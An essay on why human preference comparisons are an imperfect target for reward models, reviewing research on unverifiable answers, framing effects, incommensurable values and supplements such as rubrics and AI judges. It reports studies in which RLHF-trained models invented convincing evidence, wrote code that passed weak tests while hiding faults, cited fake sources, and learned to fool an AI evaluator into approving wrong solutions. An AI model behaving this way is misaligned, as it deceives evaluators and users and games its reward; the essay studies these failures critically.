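Suppose a developer avoids disagreement between people by fitting a reward model to as many comparisons as they want from one careful annotator. The model's scores could predict that person's choices about as well as anything can and still be a poor guide to what the person wants. Annotators can't judge the parts of an answer they can't check, and they usually choose within minutes, before they have used either answer. Their choice may depend on how the developer words the question or which other answers they see. They may also care about several things that can't be measured on one scale.

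### Answers that people cannot check

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) gives a simple case. Someone has to look up the sources to tell an answer that is sourced from one that only looks sourced, and developers who collect preferences usually skip that step because it is expensive.

Suppose an annotator compares a plain answer that has real sources with a more impressive one that has invented sources. The annotator checks the sources 30% of the time and, after checking, always chooses the answer with real ones. The rest of the time, they judge by appearance and choose the impressive answer 80% of the time. The answer with real sources wins $0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.2 = 44\%$ of comparisons, so the other answer's score is higher by $\ln(0.56/0.44) = 0.24$. Collecting more comparisons would only make the estimate of this gap more precise. If the reference model gave both answers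 equally often, a policy trained with a KL penalty of 0.1 would give the answer with invented sources about 11 times as often as the one with real sources.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked whether a policy can please people without being correct. Most research on over-optimization instead examines whether a policy can raise its score without pleasing people. In the question-answering task, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes, with access to the passage, to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could write and run their own tests. The 35 question-answering evaluators were native English speakers hired through Upwork, and the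 10 programming evaluators were students with Python experience. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

For question answering, the researchers trained Llama-2-7B with PPO against two different reward models. They trained one to predict people's verdicts on answers to this kind of question, and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they had too few human judgments to fit a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for the problem. Evaluators in a pilot study had similarly relied on two or three simple tests.

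The table shows how evaluators did before and after this training. The first pair of figures covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

| Training reward | Wrong answers accepted, before | After | All judgments that were mistaken, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model for these questions | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reward model from Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
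| Two easiest programming tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the answers after training, but the answers were barely more correct. In the first row, evaluators were wrong more than half the time after training.

The evaluators seem to have been as careful with the trained models as with the untrained ones. For question answering, they used the full three minutes with both versions. For programming, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The trained question-answering model argued more consistently and invented more convincing evidence. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so evaluators depended more on their tests. One of its programs passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 27% of the problem's full test set. The untrained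 model's program for the same problem passed 58% of the full set, but its error was easier to find.

When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled evaluators far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the problem. They also tested a probe, a detector based on a model's internal activations. It detected bad code almost perfectly in a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write it, but did little better than chance on the models in this experiment.

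The evaluators judged one answer at a time, so the experiment doesn't directly measure mistakes in comparisons. It also covers only answers that are right or wrong. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) argues that reward hacking makes language models indifferent to truth more generally, which leads to empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true but misleading statements. An annotator could miss many of these even after confirming every fact.

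### Doubts about the experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (December 2025), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reran part of the experiment and found serious flaws in the setup. In the question-answering task, the code cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens before passing it to the policy. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened stories lacked the information needed to determine the right answer. The reward models did not receive the story at all. The policy therefore had little to gain except by arguing better, and in the rerun it chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time. In the programming task, the code truncated about a third of the problem descriptions.

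Chandna and colleagues then corrected the setup that used the Chatbot Arena reward model. They switched to Llama 3.1, which can read a whole story, gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, while in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%.

In their summary, they attribute the whole effect to the missing text, but one of their own tests suggests it was only part of the cause. When they cut the text again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the score rose. The newer language model or the added reasoning must therefore explain part of the difference.

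*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from the original authors. They write that popular training software often truncates text, and that they hid the story from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long source. The second point is partly reasonable, but a developer who wanted correct answers would not normally hide most of the story from the model that has to answer.

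Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, and no one else seems to have replicated it. They accept that optimizing for approval creates an incentive to mislead. The evaluators did make mistakes, and the experiment is good evidence that people can fail to notice when a model has become more persuasive without becoming more accurate. It is weak evidence about how often ordinary preference training produces such a model.

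### Judging an answer before using it

Some faults show up only after a person acts on an answer. Suppose someone asks whether a laptop will run their video-editing program. One answer says yes, and the other says it depends on the graphics card and explains how to check. The first answer may seem more helpful after two minutes' reading, but the person may change their mind if they buy the laptop and the program won't start.

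*RLHS* (2025) describes a method that shows evaluators a simulated outcome before they judge the answer. In simulations of three kinds of consultation, and in experiments with people, training on these later judgments served users better than training on immediate ones, and users remained highly satisfied. The method depends on an accurate simulation. The researchers note that a simple simulation may miss consequences that unfold over many steps, which often matter most in health or career advice.

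Using an answer can change what a person wants, so a later judgment isn't always better. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that people's preferences adapt to their circumstances, including oppressive or addictive ones. Someone who talks to a chatbot every evening for a month may come to prefer it to their friends. A developer who collected judgments at the end of the month would then reward the chatbot for causing that change. Tan and colleagues see no obvious way to separate legitimate changes of preference from illegitimate ones, so a developer who waits for later judgments still has to decide which of a person's judgments should count.

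### Choices that depend on the question

Random errors average out over many judgments, but the wording of the question and the order of the answers can bias many judgments in the same direction.

Suppose answer A beats answer B 60% of the time when the annotator sees A first, and 45% of the time when they see B first. Under the Bradley–Terry model, these rates imply a utility gap of 0.10 in A's favor and a bonus of 0.30 for whichever answer comes first. A developer who always showed A first would estimate the gap at 0.41, but one who used both orders equally often could estimate the bonus and remove it. The wording of the question is harder to correct for, because no neutral version can serve as a baseline. An annotator may choose one answer when asked which is more helpful and the other when asked which is more honest, and both questions are reasonable.

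Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that some judgments are not preferences. People may answer without having an opinion, form one on the spot from cues in the question, or understand the same question differently. In two datasets for preference training, they found that inconsistency was systematic and leaned in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and shifted average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale.

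These are large changes, but they don't show that the remaining labels are right. Inconsistent annotators may also differ from the others in language or background, so removing them changes whose views the data contain as well as how noisy the data are.

*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) studies choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that an experimenter has swapped the option they chose for the one they rejected. Annotators did not detect the swaps, and training reward models on the resulting unstable labels did not visibly change the standard measures of their quality. An annotator who misses a swap may still have had a real preference and forgotten which of two similar texts they chose. But the result casts doubt on the reasons annotators give afterwards, since they may be defending a choice they never made. The paper recommends recording annotators' confidence, checking their choices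 for consistency, or having them state their criteria before they choose.

AI judges can be unstable too. Devine had GPT-4 rank the same seven answers five times, changing only the order of the answers and the order in which GPT-4 had to discuss them. Only 20.2% of the bottom answers came last every time. In five of six languages, training on the more consistent half of the rankings worked at least as well as training on all of them, although GPT-4 Turbo, a model closely related to the judge, scored the results. Consistency is also an incomplete test of a judge, because one that always ranked answers with bold type higher would be perfectly consistent.

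To correct a systematic error, a developer has to decide which choices are errors, and can't do so from the choices alone. Suppose the chance that an annotator picks the first answer is $\sigma(\beta(r_1 - r_2))$, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are how much they value each answer and $\beta$ measures how reliably they choose what they value. If the first answer wins 73% of the time, the annotator may value it 1 unit more than the second and have a $\beta$ of 1. Or they may value it 1 unit less and have a $\beta$ of −1, which means they tend to choose what they dislike. The second explanation is absurd, but it fits the data equally well, and more comparisons wouldn't rule it out.

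Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018 that favoring simpler explanations does not rule out such alternatives. Tan and colleagues, who cite this result, propose assuming that people use their limited time and attention sensibly, so that decisions people make after longer thought would count for more. This assumption seems reasonable, but it comes from the developer's judgment about people rather than from the data.

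### Several values in one number

In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from his course on preference training, Lambert lists what a reward model compresses into one number: helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length and taste, along with effects of the annotator's culture and the interface they used. With enough varied comparisons, a developer could estimate how one annotator weighs accuracy against warmth, as long as that weighting stays the same.

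How much an annotator values a quality often depends on the task. The annotator may want more warmth in a birthday message than in an answer about a drug dose. Tan and colleagues consider a single score acceptable for narrow tasks, such as buying groceries, planning a trip or solving math homework, where people usually know how to weigh quality against cost or correctness against length. They doubt that scores learned for one kind of task will carry over to others.

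They also argue that some options can't be ranked. In their example, a person has to choose between staying in a democracy where they face a severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. The person may prefer neither option and still not regard them as equally good.

When someone is evenly split between two answers, a small improvement to one of them can show whether the person values them equally or has no common scale for comparing them. Suppose someone is split 50–50 between an answer that advises staying and one that advises leaving. If the two have equal utility, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that an improvement worth 0.5 units, such as a clearer explanation, should make the improved answer win 62% of the time. If the person remains split 50–50, the answers were not equal, and the person has no common scale for what they offer.

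A random utility model with one score per answer can't represent this case, so it treats the even split as a tie. If a trivial difference in style then gives one answer a slight lead, training can amplify that lead until the language model gives many people firm advice on a question the annotator could not decide.

### Preferences as a target and as evidence

Tan and colleagues use these points to argue more broadly against making preferences the target of alignment. Formally, a preference is only an ordering of two options, without the reasons behind it. An annotator might choose an answer because it is honest or because they like its confident prose, and these reasons would lead to different choices in a new situation. According to Tan and colleagues, people first evaluate options using concepts such as helpfulness or beauty, weigh those evaluations against one another where they can, and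 then choose, so their preferences are products of their values and reasons. A system that learns only the preferences may extend them in ways the person would reject.

They add that even a complete and consistent set of preferences may not be a good guide to action. Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, covers how to satisfy preferences but not which preferences are acceptable. Suppose a developer asks users whether they would enjoy a language model that can generate copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. The same users might still object to such a model after considering the law and the authors' rights.

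Tan and colleagues would instead align each AI system with standards that suit its role, and have the people it affects negotiate those standards. They suggest that a good general assistant would avoid presuming to know what a person wants, leave hard choices to the person, put their deeper values ahead of an immediate request, and refuse to harm others. They say they can't give a definitive list of such standards.

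A developer could accept most of this and keep the reward model. The score only has to be a summary that leads to better answers, not a theory of human values. McFadden's group forecast BART's share of commuters almost exactly, even though parts of its model were wrong. Tan and colleagues come close to this view when they observe that annotators usually judge whether an answer meets a standard such as truthfulness, not which answer they would personally want, and that preferences "merely serve as data" for learning the standard. Their alternative also needs human judgment, because someone has to write the standards, settle conflicts between them and decide whether an answer meets them.

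The comparison with BART also shows why this reply is weak. Training moves a policy towards the answers that the score overrates, whereas the BART forecast did not send commuters wherever the model was most mistaken. Leaving something out of the model may therefore hardly affect its predictions but can become a serious fault when a policy is trained on the score. To find out whether the summary is still useful, the developer needs evidence besides the score and the approval of the same annotators.

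The kind of human judgment also matters. When two people disagree about which answer is better, they may have nothing to check, whereas they can look up whether a source exists. The critique seems right that a high score doesn't prove that people want an answer. It gives much less reason to stop collecting comparisons of qualities that people can judge by reading, such as the tone of a condolence letter.

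### What the supplements still take from people

Developers and researchers have ways to narrow each gap, but all of them use human judgment at some point.

| Problem | Supplement | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators can't find the errors | Critiques, debates and other help for evaluators | Whether the evidence supports the answer |
| Annotators can't find the errors | Rewards from checkable answers | Which answers or tests count as correct |
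| Annotators choose before using the answer | Simulated outcomes | Whether the outcome is good |
| Choices vary with the question and the annotator | Written principles that an AI judge applies | What the principles are and which has priority |
| One number combines several values | Rubrics with separate criteria | Which criteria to include and how much each counts |

Help for evaluators directs their attention to likely errors. For example, the instructions in Chandna and colleagues' corrected experiment describe a checker that marks a quotation as verified if its exact words appear in the story. A judge no longer has to search for the quotation but must still decide whether it supports the answer. Selective quotation was one way the trained model misled Wen and colleagues' evaluators. They note that researchers have rarely tested such help on errors that are hard to spot.

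Devine describes Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, as a method in which a language model revises its own answers to follow researchers' written principles. The original and revised answers then become training data. In other methods, an AI judge compares or scores the answers directly. Using one judge removes the differences between annotators, but the result still depends on how the researchers word the principles. Devine cites earlier work in which people rated models trained on AI feedback about as highly as models trained on human feedback, so human judgment remained the standard of success. *Aligning to Illusions* warns against treating AI judges as simple replacements for human ones, because the AI judges it tested relied on superficial cues.

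A policy can also learn to fool an AI judge. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), an evaluator answered questions about a language model's solutions, and those answers determined the model's reward. Accuracy rose at first, then fell sharply while the reward kept rising, because the model had learned to make the evaluator answer "Yes" for wrong solutions. Giving the evaluator the correct answer for only 1% of the prompts prevented this drop. This is encouraging because a few careful human labels may help a lot, but the method requires prompts that have a correct answer.

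Rubrics score values separately before combining them, while an overall comparison combines them from the start. Suppose one answer is accurate but neither warm nor brief, and another is warm and brief but inaccurate. If accuracy counts for 3 points and the other criteria for 1 each, the accurate answer wins by 3 to 2. If all three count equally, it loses by 2 to 1. People can see and dispute these weights, but the rubric doesn't determine what they should be. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) trained a policy against written criteria, then checked it with human comparisons. Three non-experts compared 150 pairs of answers from the original and trained models without knowing which was which.

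Checkable rewards remove the annotator from training more fully than other methods do. A program can compare a calculation with the known result, or confirm that an answer follows an instruction. Lambert describes generating one answer with an instruction to write in lowercase and one without, then labeling the one that complies as better, which costs nothing. However, many checks rely on judgments that people made earlier and with more time. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, people working without a time limit had written the tests for the programming problems, an average of 34 for each, and groups of three to five had settled the correct answers to the reading questions. A check also covers only what its writers thought to test, and the policy that had to pass just two easy tests learned to write programs whose faults were harder to find.

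### Where developers still use human rankings

Lambert calls the collection of preference data the most opaque part of this kind of training, so it is hard to tell how much the leading developers still rely on human rankings. In his lecture, which cites figures from 2026, he says developers use preferences when no right answer exists, for example to decide which of two poems is better or which tone is kinder. He writes that almost everyone who trains on such data uses pairs of outputs and keeps any ratings separately. A typical contract for human data costs around $500,000, and developers throw away much of the first batches while they work out their goals and methods.

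Developers have confirmed parts of this account in their publications. Meta used human comparisons and rankings for Llama 3 in 2024. NVIDIA has released human preference data in its HelpSteer series, including an edition in 2025, and Lambert connects the series with the company's open Nemotron models. OpenAI's account of the withdrawn GPT-4o update shows that the company tested models on side-by-side preferences before release, but it does not show that these preferences were also used as training data.

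Human comparisons are also an established way to evaluate language models. Arena, the company behind Chatbot Arena, reached annualized revenue of about $100 million in 2026, roughly eight months after it began selling such comparisons to businesses.

Outsiders still can't trace how a leading developer's instructions to annotators affect their choices and then the model's behavior. OpenAI published the full instructions for InstructGPT's annotators in 2022. The document later went offline, and Lambert now hosts a recovered copy. OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024, describes how its models should behave, but Lambert notes that outsiders can't check whether a trained model reflects the instructions its annotators received.
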